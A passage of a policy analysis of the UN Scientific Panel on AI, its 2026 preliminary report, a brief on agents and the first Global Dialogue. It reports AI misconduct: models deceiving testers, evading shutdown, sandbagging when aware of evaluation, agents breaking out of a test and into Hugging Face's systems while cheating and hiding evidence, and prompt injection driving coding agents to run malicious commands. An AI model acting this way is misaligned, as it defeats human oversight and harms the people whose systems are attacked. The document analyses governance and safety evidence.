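| Safety or alignment of advanced AI | 3 | Bengio, Lu, Nickel |
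| Language models, AI agents, robustness or cybersecurity | 4 | Alhanai, Rokach, Savarese, Teo |
| Ethics, rights, governance or social effects | 10 | Coeckelbergh, Heidari, Korolova, Livingstone, Ludermir, Neznamov, Orji, Ravindran, Ressa, Song |
| AI in science, health, environment or development | 8 | Barral, Demirköz, Dieng, Dramé, Kumar, Marivate, Mateen, Tadesse |
| Other computer science and AI research | 15 | Bissyandé, Bravo, Coello Coello, El-Assady, Kim, Korhonen, Matsuo, Nakatumba Nabende, Orús, Ottley, Palmer, Pirker, Sankowski, Schölkopf, Wang |

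Some of these classifications are debatable and the short biographies omit a lot, so three is a minimum for the number of safety specialists. None of the 40 biographies mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities, or biological or chemical weapons. By the broader count, seven members, a little over a sixth of the Panel, work on or close to frontier risk. That roughly matches the weight of safety in the resolution, where it is one of seven themes. The selectors followed the mandate, but the resulting Panel will depend on outside experts for the details of frontier risk.

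Eight members hold a post at a company, according to their biographies. Four work for large American technology firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The other four are Neznamov at Sberbank, Román Orús at the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, Tuka Alhanai at the AI services firm Ghamut, and Awa Bousso Dramé at CoastGIS. The count excludes members who founded a company but list no current job there, such as Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

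Nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta train frontier models, but only Nickel's biography links him to research on those models. Barral's biography describes her work as AI research and healthcare innovation, and CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reports that Tadesse works in a Microsoft laboratory for sustainability, humanitarian work and health. The Panel therefore has some corporate influence to guard against but little inside knowledge of the newest models.

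Only two of the 40 members are American, but at least eleven have professional ties to the United States. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, who uses AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor of linguistics and computer science. Six other members have posts at American universities: Adji Bousso Dieng, Hoda Heidari, Aleksandra Korolova, Alvitta Ottley, Ressa and Savarese. Barral, Nickel and Tadesse work for American companies.

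The same gap affects the representation of developing countries. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a meeting where diplomats and experts welcomed the fact that nearly half the members come from developing regions. They also heard that about 2% of AI research originates in Africa, whereas eight of the Panel's members are African. Yet Dieng, who is Senegalese, works at Princeton, and Rita Orji, who is Nigerian, works at a Canadian university. Such members may know their countries' needs well, but appointing them does not by itself build research capacity there.

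### Bengio and Ressa as Co-Chairs

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as Co-Chairs. Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, is known for her work on press freedom and disinformation, which is mostly outside frontier risk.

Bengio has put frontier risk at the centre of his public work. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that, if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to control such systems reliably (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He also supported international "red lines" and asked for technical means of verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

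As Co-Chair, Bengio cannot put those demands in the Panel's report, because the mandate allows no recommendations. His election makes it unlikely that the Panel will neglect frontier risk, and he knows the evidence as well as anyone. But a sceptical government can also easily argue that one of the Panel's chairs is campaigning for a cause. Sharing the post with Ressa and writing for 38 other members weakens that argument, provided readers can see how the Panel settles disagreements. On the day of the appointment, the British representative similarly urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

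### The American position

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but its tone had changed within a month. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the same Security Council meeting as Bengio. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that he rejected outright any attempt by international organisations to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. He said the way forward lay in the independence and sovereignty of nations.

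The UN launched the Dialogue the next day, at an informal meeting under the President of the General Assembly. Guterres said that every country would now have a seat at the table. The US government did not attend, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Microsoft and Meta did attend, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing capacity gaps between nations. Meta called for cooperation between governments and companies and encouraged other countries to follow the White House's AI plan.

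The United States made its fullest statement on the Panel at the February vote. Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission to the UN, called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's "mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP reports that the United States also said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

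Later that month, at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios criticized the Dialogue, which had not yet held its first full session. The Daily Tribune (2026) quotes him as saying that such forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing on safety and speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

CSIS traces this position to the administration's race with China and to its doubts about large-scale risk. The administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and regards international rules as an obstacle. In his Security Council speech, Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". If the administration does not accept that the danger is serious, a better-designed UN body will not win it over.

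The American position is less sweeping than Kratsios's best-known sentence suggests. A State Department spokesperson told NBC News that the United States would "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation and reflect American values. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump promised the Assembly an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". Trump was proposing to use AI for verification, not to open American AI to inspection, but he did not reject verification or UN involvement in principle.

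### Replies to the three objections

Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered the charge of overreach by telling NBC News that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the new mechanisms are platforms for cooperation. He is right about the text of the resolution, which gives neither body power to regulate. The United States had also taken a broader view of the UN's remit in 2024, when it led the Assembly's first resolution on AI.

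The UN's FAQ describes the Panel less carefully, calling it an "early-warning system" although governments had removed early warnings from the draft mandate. Supporters can sound ambitious too. After the vote, Spain's representative said that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The United States is not alone in worrying about the mandate. In June, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni, welcomed the Panel's progress but wanted its work "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States" (*Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026).

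The warning about authoritarian influence is weak when applied to the Panel, because China and Russia have three of the 40 seats between them and no government can approve or amend the report. It is more plausible for the Dialogue, where governments negotiate with each other. China told the Security Council that the UN should play "a central role in AI governance", and CSIS regards China's support for the UN as partly a way to weaken American leadership, which is easier when the United States is absent.

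The complaint about transparency is the most justified of the three, because the UN has published the criteria and the result but little about the steps in between. Other governments were more satisfied. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the appointments. The Group of 77, which had asked for a transparent and merit-based selection, supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The European Union welcomed the Panel on behalf of its members and fifteen other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. These endorsements don't explain how the reviewers chose between the 2,600 candidates. The UN could largely settle that question by publishing its scoring method.

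### What the objection costs each function

Most frontier developers are American, so the United States can do more than any other government to help or hinder coordination. CSIS concludes that the US rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance". The rejection harms some of the five functions more than others, because some depend on a government's consent and others on the cooperation of scientists or companies.

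Commitments that require outside verification would be weakened most. Foreign inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Texas without the US government's consent, even if the company that owns it agrees. An American developer could invite outside auditors and publish their findings, but other governments would be relying on an arrangement the company could end at any time.

The loss is nearly as serious for agreed limits. If the United States stays out of the consultations on common understandings in 2027, other governments may agree on a threshold for severe risk that does not apply where companies build most of these models. If it takes part without changing its position, it can resist any wording that sets such a threshold. Companies may still adopt a threshold voluntarily, and governments with large markets can require it of anyone who sells there. Either approach would produce limits,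 but they would have gaps.

Incident notification depends on who learns of a failure first. When an American model fails, the developer usually learns first, and then perhaps the US government. The developer can warn a foreign hospital or ministry directly, but it has commercial reasons to delay and may lack the authority to share intelligence about an attacker. The UN process has no notification system, so the US objection has little immediate effect on notification, but it makes such a system harder to add later. The United States could still exchange warnings with China or its allies outside the UN.

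The US objection has little effect on joint testing for now, because neither UN body was going to test models. National institutes can still work with each other and with developers. The Dialogue would be less useful for comparing methods if the American institute stayed away, because that institute has far easier access to developers than most of its counterparts do.

The Panel can do much of the work of shared assessment without American consent. Its members rely on published research, and the US government's vote did not remove Kumar, Palmer or the employees of American companies. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April, so other governments can cover at least some of the costs. The Panel does lose any unpublished test results that American officials might have shared. Getting governments to accept an assessment as a basis for their decisions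 is a more lasting difficulty, and without that acceptance the assessment is not shared. Nickel can help the Panel understand frontier models, but he cannot commit Meta to anything or make the White House accept the Panel's findings.

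## The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The 58-page report describes what AI can do, who benefits from it and what could go wrong (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Governments concerned about frontier risk could already consult a specialised review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February and was also chaired by Bengio. The UN report covers far more ground, so its value for frontier risk depends on how much space it gives the subject and whether it adds anything to the earlier review.

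### Three months of work

The 40 members first met on 3 March and finished the report in about three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said at the launch that they had written the text itself "in about a month and a half" and that its figures ran only to May, according to the automatic transcript on the United Nations website.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She told reporters that such a varied group moves towards the centre because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

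That is plausible, but readers cannot check it. The Panel says one of its tasks is to document scientific disagreement, yet it gives no confidence levels for its findings and records no dissent. An official who reads that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI cannot tell whether 39 members are sure of this or 25. The preliminary report states how many meetings were held but does not set out the procedures for handling disagreement that Britain had asked for in February.

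The haste shows in at least two small errors, neither of which affects a finding. The executive summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those of 1945, while the economics chapter gives the earlier year as 1940. Bengio's safety report also appears twice in the list of 386 references, under different numbers.

A more troubling passage, on healthcare, credits an unnamed AI assistant in "a national digital health application" with 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a foreign rival. The cited source is a trade magazine article about a product of SberHealth, a Russian company in the same group as Sberbank, which employs the Panel member Andrei Neznamov. There is no evidence that he contributed to the passage. Members must disclose their interests so that readers can judge such cases, but the preliminary report neither names the product nor reproduces the disclosures.

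The Assembly had provided no new money, so the Panel depended on donors. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not say how much each gave. The donors include no AI company and neither the American nor the Chinese government, which helps the Panel's claim to independence, but with only four donors, losing one could hurt the Panel's work.

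Amandeep Gill coordinates the secretariat with eight people from his office. Three drafters came from the United Nations University. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. None of the rapporteurs came from a body that tests frontier models. The drafters answered only to the Panel on content, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings.

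### How much of the text concerns frontier risk

The report presents eight general findings and then covers seven domains: AI science and its likely course; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance and reliability. It has no separate domain for frontier risk. It discusses the subject in the security chapter, alongside water consumption and electronic waste, and most fully in two of the general findings, on measuring AI and on AI agents.

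The main text is about 15,000 words long, excluding references. By a rough paragraph-by-paragraph count, about a tenth of it deals directly with cyberattacks, biological or chemical misuse, deception by models or loss of control. Adding the passages on testing frontier models, the risks of releasing them openly and incident reporting raises the share to just under a fifth. Similarly, three of the fifteen numbered sections on findings and domains are largely about these subjects. Which passages to count is debatable, and another reader's figure could be several percentage points higher or lower.

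The subject already had about the same weight in the resolution and in the Panel's membership, but the order of the text makes it more prominent. The finding on measurement comes first, and the central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Ministers who read only the summary will notice the subject, but the report gives officials little help in writing rules about it.

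### Tests that companies design and models may recognise

Most of what governments know about the newest models comes from the developers. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and official experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent outsiders check, and concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Leading companies have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, as they promised in Seoul, but nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds.

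Test results may also be misleading. The Panel reports growing evidence of deception, in which a model systematically misleads people about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with both traits could do badly on purpose in a test of hacking skills, then use its full ability after release.

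This matters for joint testing because a British and a Japanese institute that run the same test on such a model could both be falsely reassured. Examining the model's internals may help, for instance with a program that predicts from its internal activity whether it is being honest. But outside testers can do this with closed models only if the company gives them deeper access than they usually have.

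In its best-known sentence on loss of control, the Panel says there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. The Panel does not claim that agents usually disobey or that a catastrophe is likely, and it gives no probability for either.

### Agents that act, and agents that do research

The Panel considers AI agents a "step change" for governance because they carry out tasks instead of only producing text. It expects the risk of losing control to grow as agents get more freedom to act. Current oversight has no robust way to detect a model that behaves well only while it expects supervision, or one that covertly pursues a goal of its own. Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically help. The Panel would rather assign people to the decisions with the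 most uncertainty and ethical weight, and to results that no automatic check can verify.

Agents also help build the next generation of AI. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, they outperform human experts on tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on tasks of eight hours. The Panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since. It also writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI for 75% of their new code. The only source it cites is a blog post by the head of Google, so the figure presumably describes only Google. The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research until people can no longer supervise the result.

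The chapter on AI science fits poorly with this. It divides the future into short, medium and long term without dates or probabilities, and places self-improving agents in the long term. Bengio, who co-wrote the chapter, said at the launch that some people in the companies thought AI might take over building its successors in as little as 18 months or two years, though he himself was agnostic. A government that relied only on the chapter would probably plan more slowly than one that had also heard Bengio's remarks.

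The Panel concludes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting must account for agents that cause harm with no identifiable person in charge. If an agent disrupts a hospital, the hospital needs to know who was running the agent before anyone can stop it or pay for the damage. The Panel mentions existing incident databases at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and an upcoming EU requirement to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. None of these would require one government to warn another within a day.

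### The evidence on hacking

The security chapter contains the most concrete evidence on misuse, in a two-page box on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and similar systems. Within weeks of testing, such models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with the new models' help, 423 in April 2026. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

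Defenders can use the same skills to repair software before an attacker finds the flaw. The developers therefore limited access to selected organisations. AI agents are also targets. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents that widely used coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Most of the material in the box comes from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The numbers may well be right, and Mozilla can count the bugs it fixed. But the Panel relied on developers' disclosures for the most dangerous capability it documents, after complaining a few chapters earlier that governments depend on them. A panel limited to existing research cannot easily avoid this dependence.

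The same chapter describes verification as an unsolved problem because nobody can reliably establish that an agent behaves as intended, does not deceive its testers and will stay under control. Outsiders therefore cannot yet confirm a company's promise that its agents will obey their instructions, although they could in principle check how much computing power the company used or whether it ran a required test.

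### Evidence that comes too late

The "evidence dilemma" is the main idea of the governance chapter. Policymakers who act now do so on weak evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to intervene. For example, a government that waits for proof that a model can help a novice make a pathogen may not have it until there is an outbreak. Recognizing the dilemma does not settle how much evidence is enough, and acting early can also be a mistake, for instance if it keeps a useful model away from hospitals for no benefit. At the launch, Bengio advised choosing policies that hold up in several possible futures, including one in which progress stalls.

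The chapter counts more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and finds them fragmented and rarely tested for their effects. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Panel describes the summits, the network of safety institutes and other venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists.

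The Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, but this sentence comes close to one, and the UN, its parent organisation, would benefit. American officials who see the UN track as an overreach could reasonably quote it. The idea is sensible, since developers hold most of the information and no permanent forum brings them together with all governments.

### Figures with a short life

The Panel reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. Newer models had passed 45% by September. The Panel also reported a score of 88% on most of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of all the problems and released a corrected version on 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Since the Panel's data end in May, its 88% must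 refer to the uncorrected version. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the corrected test, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

The executive summary also reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The chart uses measurements by METR, an American research organisation, and its scale ends at four hours. By 8 May, however, METR had estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), which the Panel cites. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours, so its method had reached its limit before the Panel's report came out.

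Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The Panel cites a finding by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI. Their August update puts the gap at 19%.

The report's rates of change have stayed current longer than its scores. The Panel shows Epoch AI's general index of capabilities rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, and Epoch AI's September 2026 update still puts the rate at about 14. An annual report would be more useful to governments if it led with such rates.

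The figures on concentration matter more for coordination, because limits that did not include the United States and China would miss about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. In 2025 the United States had 75% of that computing power and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models.

### What the military exclusion removed

Because of the military exclusion, the members left out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

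The report gives one paragraph to chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists, in a list of topics on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. According to that paragraph, studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but the size of the risk remains poorly understood. The report mentions biological threats only in passing elsewhere. The Panel does not report how much help current models give a novice, or what the companies' own tests have found.

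Calling this an evidence gap is fair, because the evidence is uncertain. But the military exclusion cannot explain why the Panel wrote so little about non-state misuse, which its mandate allows it to cover. A lack of time and of specialists in such weapons may explain it better. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, treats such weapons as a risk in their own right. Governments that wanted to revive the Seoul plan for common thresholds would have to consult that report.

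The exclusion did less damage to the evidence on hacking, because the Panel could still describe what Mythos can do to civilian software. But the passages on cyber and biological misuse identify attackers as criminals, "bad actors" or private groups, never as states. Governments run some of the most capable hacking operations, so a finance ministry reading the chapter learns how much the tools have improved but little about the opponents best able to use them.

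### The first brief

In July the Panel announced thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and named space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets as possible further topics. It did not list frontier risk, though it left room for other pressing issues.

Events changed the order of the briefs, and the first, published on 21 September, was *AI Agents, Misalignment, and Loss of Human Control Risks*. It examines how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's central argument that better systems make fewer errors of incompetence, such as wrong answers due to missing knowledge, but that greater competence can make misalignment worse.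 A misaligned system consistently works towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions.

The brief places the incident in the second category. Nobody had told the agents to cheat on the evaluation or hide the evidence, yet they worked together to do both. Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The preliminary report had cited mainly laboratory evidence on this point, so the brief strengthened the Panel's case considerably.

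The Panel's brief still relied on other people's investigations. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the brief's figures of around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which match those METR published on 26 August. The brief came out less than four weeks after METR's publication, which is quick for a UN body. But the attack it explained had taken place about ten weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the UN FAQ's description of the Panel as an "early-warning system".

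The brief also settled that the Panel can publish between annual reports. The Panel reads the resolution as allowing briefs "in addition", so it need not wait for its next annual report, due in May 2027, to address a new danger. Guterres supported the brief and encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. Those experts could supply some of the inside knowledge the Panel lacks.

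### Two reports with one chair

| | UN preliminary report | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | British commission after the Bletchley summit |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | Bengio, with about 100 experts for the first full edition |
| Role of governments | Can comment, cannot amend | Nominees on a panel that advises the chair |
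| Funding | Three governments and a foundation | British government |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of advanced AI |
| Main audience | All member states and the public | Governments at the AI summits, and specialists |

The two are closer in origin than the table suggests. A notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* says Bengio was a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when Britain chose him. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* shows that the UN again helped put forward experts, as did the United States and China.

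The Panel cites the 2026 edition only seven times among 386 references, but several of those citations support its main claims about frontier risk, including that companies largely design their own safety tests, as well as its account of alignment risks and the evidence dilemma. A government should therefore not count the two documents as independent confirmation of each other. They share some evidence and a chair, Bengio, so if he has misjudged something, the mistake could appear in both.

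In response to the charge of duplication, the United Nations says that the Panel fills a gap no existing body addresses, and that its assessments are ongoing while others are one-off or limited in time. The second claim is not quite fair to the safety report, which has appeared in an interim and two full editions since 2024. The report's future does depend on British funding, though. The Panel has a mandate from the Assembly, but that doesn't guarantee it money either.

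The preliminary report's coverage of the science of frontier risk mostly duplicates the safety report in less detail, and a specialist at a safety institute would learn little from it. The preliminary report is more useful on how frontier risk affects countries that build no frontier models. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as scams through mobile payment services in East Africa. Companies that test mainly in English could miss both problems.

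The Panel also has a wider reach than the safety report. Its executive summary is available in all six official UN languages, and its members come from many countries that had no seat at Bletchley. Ambassadors from these countries may find it easier to cite a UN document than one Britain paid for. The two reports would complement each other better if the Panel left the general review of frontier science to the safety report and used its briefs for new incidents and for countries that others overlook.

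### How governments and journalists received it

Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Xinhua's coverage does not show that the Chinese government agrees with the warning. Coverage in the technology press was calmer. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) stressed the Panel's view that AI is neither inherently good nor bad but needs better safeguards.

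Many governments seem to have cared more about other parts of the text. Bengio said at the launch that member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty when he and Ressa briefed the General Assembly on 19 June. These are legitimate concerns, and for most of the UN's members they are more immediate than loss of control.

The Panel has had some trouble finding the right tone. In the July press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that on 21 September, the day the brief came out, she criticised a debate that swings between killer robots and indifference. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio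 asked for a clear line between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate. Stating confidence levels in its reports would be one way for the Panel to draw that line.

The sharpest criticism at the July launch came from reporters, who questioned the ban on recommendations. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. An AFP reporter recalled that climate scientists had also described and explained for decades, "and it didn't work". Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that neutrality made the text usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following week. But the resolution did not call for governments to agree on anything in Geneva, and left the common understandings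 to the second Dialogue in 2027.

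## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Governments had the Panel's report but did not have to agree on anything, so the meeting produced no declaration. Its records include a programme, transcripts, many written submissions and a summary that the chairs produced two months later. They give a fair idea of how much opportunity governments had to discuss frontier risk, and how they used it.

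### Six months of consultations

Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, appointed two UN ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as Co-Chairs. Tammsaar told reporters that they had worked on the meeting for 248 days, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) from the American think tank Brookings, describes six months of structured consultations. The Co-Chairs talked to governments, invited written contributions and drafted a note on the themes, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

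Their main decision was to group the resolution's seven themes into four clusters. One cluster combined capacity gaps with open-source software and open models, and another combined human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. A third covered the social, economic and technical implications of AI. The fourth combined "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with the compatibility of governance approaches.

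A two-day meeting had to combine some topics, but this pairing steered the discussion of safety towards how countries can make their different rules compatible. That problem arises for hospital software and bank chatbots as much as for frontier models. The agenda had no separate item on whether some models are too dangerous for anyone to release.

### What 1,500 submissions show about dilution

The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

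These rankings are the most direct evidence available on dilution. Arguments about dilution usually infer what will happen to frontier risk from the number of members or topics in a forum. Here, governments and other groups ranked their priorities for the same meeting, and the rankings differed. Only governments will decide on the common understandings in 2027. If they follow their own ranking, capacity-building will get their attention first, and safety will compete with five other themes for the rest.

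The contrast is probably weaker than it sounds. The form that OECD (2026) completed allowed up to four of the seven themes, so a government could pick both capacity-building and safety. If all respondents had the same form, the ranking shows how often they picked each theme, not how strongly they felt about it. The form also asked about priorities for "active engagement by your entity". A ministry in a country with no AI safety institute could be very worried about rogue AI agents and still pick capacity-building, because it could itself do little about them.

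The respondents also selected themselves. Organisations that write to the UN about AI are not a representative sample of companies or civil society, and a few dozen with strong views could change the result for their group. Tanner and colleagues give the order of priorities but not the margins between them or the number of governments that replied.

The most serious limitation is that the form did not define "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and respondents interpreted safety differently. CCIA (2026), an American trade association for technology companies, proposed a category called "AI Safety" that included human rights, transparency and human oversight. CFG, a European think tank, called safe and trustworthy AI "the umbrella above the other three" themes it had chosen. An organisation worried about biased recruitment software could therefore tick the same box as one worried about engineered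 viruses. The submissions show that governments ranked a very broad idea of safety lower than others did, but not how many governments or other respondents cared about frontier risk.

Some capacity-building would also help with frontier risk. Maria Ressa, the Panel's Co-Chair, told ministers at the opening that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems on their own terms. A country without specialists cannot take part in joint testing, and a warning about a runaway agent is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. Spending on training such specialists would serve both aims, but the data centres and school courses that were closer to what many governments had in mind would do much less for frontier risk.

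### Who came

Published attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

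The higher figures probably count registrations, and the lower ones attendance. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered and more than 170 countries were represented, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Tammsaar gave similar numbers that day and also cited 1,800 entities. CADE's lower figures appeared with the Co-Chairs' summary, after the organisers had had time to check.

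A remark by Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, does not quite fit this explanation. On the first afternoon she said she thought 170 countries had "picked up their badges", which suggests attendance (transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*). Some of those badges may have belonged to people from companies or charities in countries whose governments sent nobody, so 163 is the safer number for government delegations.

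By that count, about 30 of the UN's 193 member states were missing. Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together, but Tammsaar admitted that "we are not yet there". Still, nearly six times as many countries took part as had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and many had not joined any of the earlier AI initiatives.

### Three minutes each

In the segments reserved for governments, each state had three minutes to speak. Heads of state or government, their deputies and speakers for groups of countries had five, and the microphones switched off automatically when the time was up. At three minutes each, statements from all 163 delegations would have taken a little over eight hours.

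The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gave the governmental segments two hours on the first day and an hour and a half on the second. That allowed at most 70 three-minute statements, assuming no pauses and no five-minute speakers, so more than half of the delegations could not have spoken there. They could try to speak in the thematic sessions, and states could also publish written statements. But eight hours of statements would have filled more than half of the scheduled meeting, with no time in those hours for replies.

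The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI had three hours on the second morning, enough to give each of the 163 delegations 66 seconds. Much of that time went to invited speakers instead, and the moderator of the first panel had 25 minutes for five people.

The programme gave the safety session three hours and the capacity-building session two, although a co-chair of the parallel session that afternoon told his audience they had three. But the safety session ran at the same time as the one on human rights, transparency and human oversight, and loss of control is relevant to both. A small delegation with one AI specialist therefore had to miss half of the discussion.

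### The morning on safety

A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, opened the safety session by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs. Countries use different sockets and voltages, but travellers can still charge their laptops because adapters exist. She thought identical AI rules were neither realistic nor entirely necessary, and that governments instead needed adapters between their different rules. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

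Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session, made the most concrete proposal, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, governments would work towards shared terminology, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for evaluating models in several languages. They would also prepare to recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates.

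This would help with two of the five functions. If Brazil and Japan describe risks and record test results in the same way, each can use the other's findings without repeating the work. Compatible incident reports would also help countries understand each other's warnings more quickly. But Bogantes did not propose requiring governments to send such warnings, and her plan has no threshold above which a model stays off the market. Leaving these out was probably sensible for a plan with a ten-month deadline.

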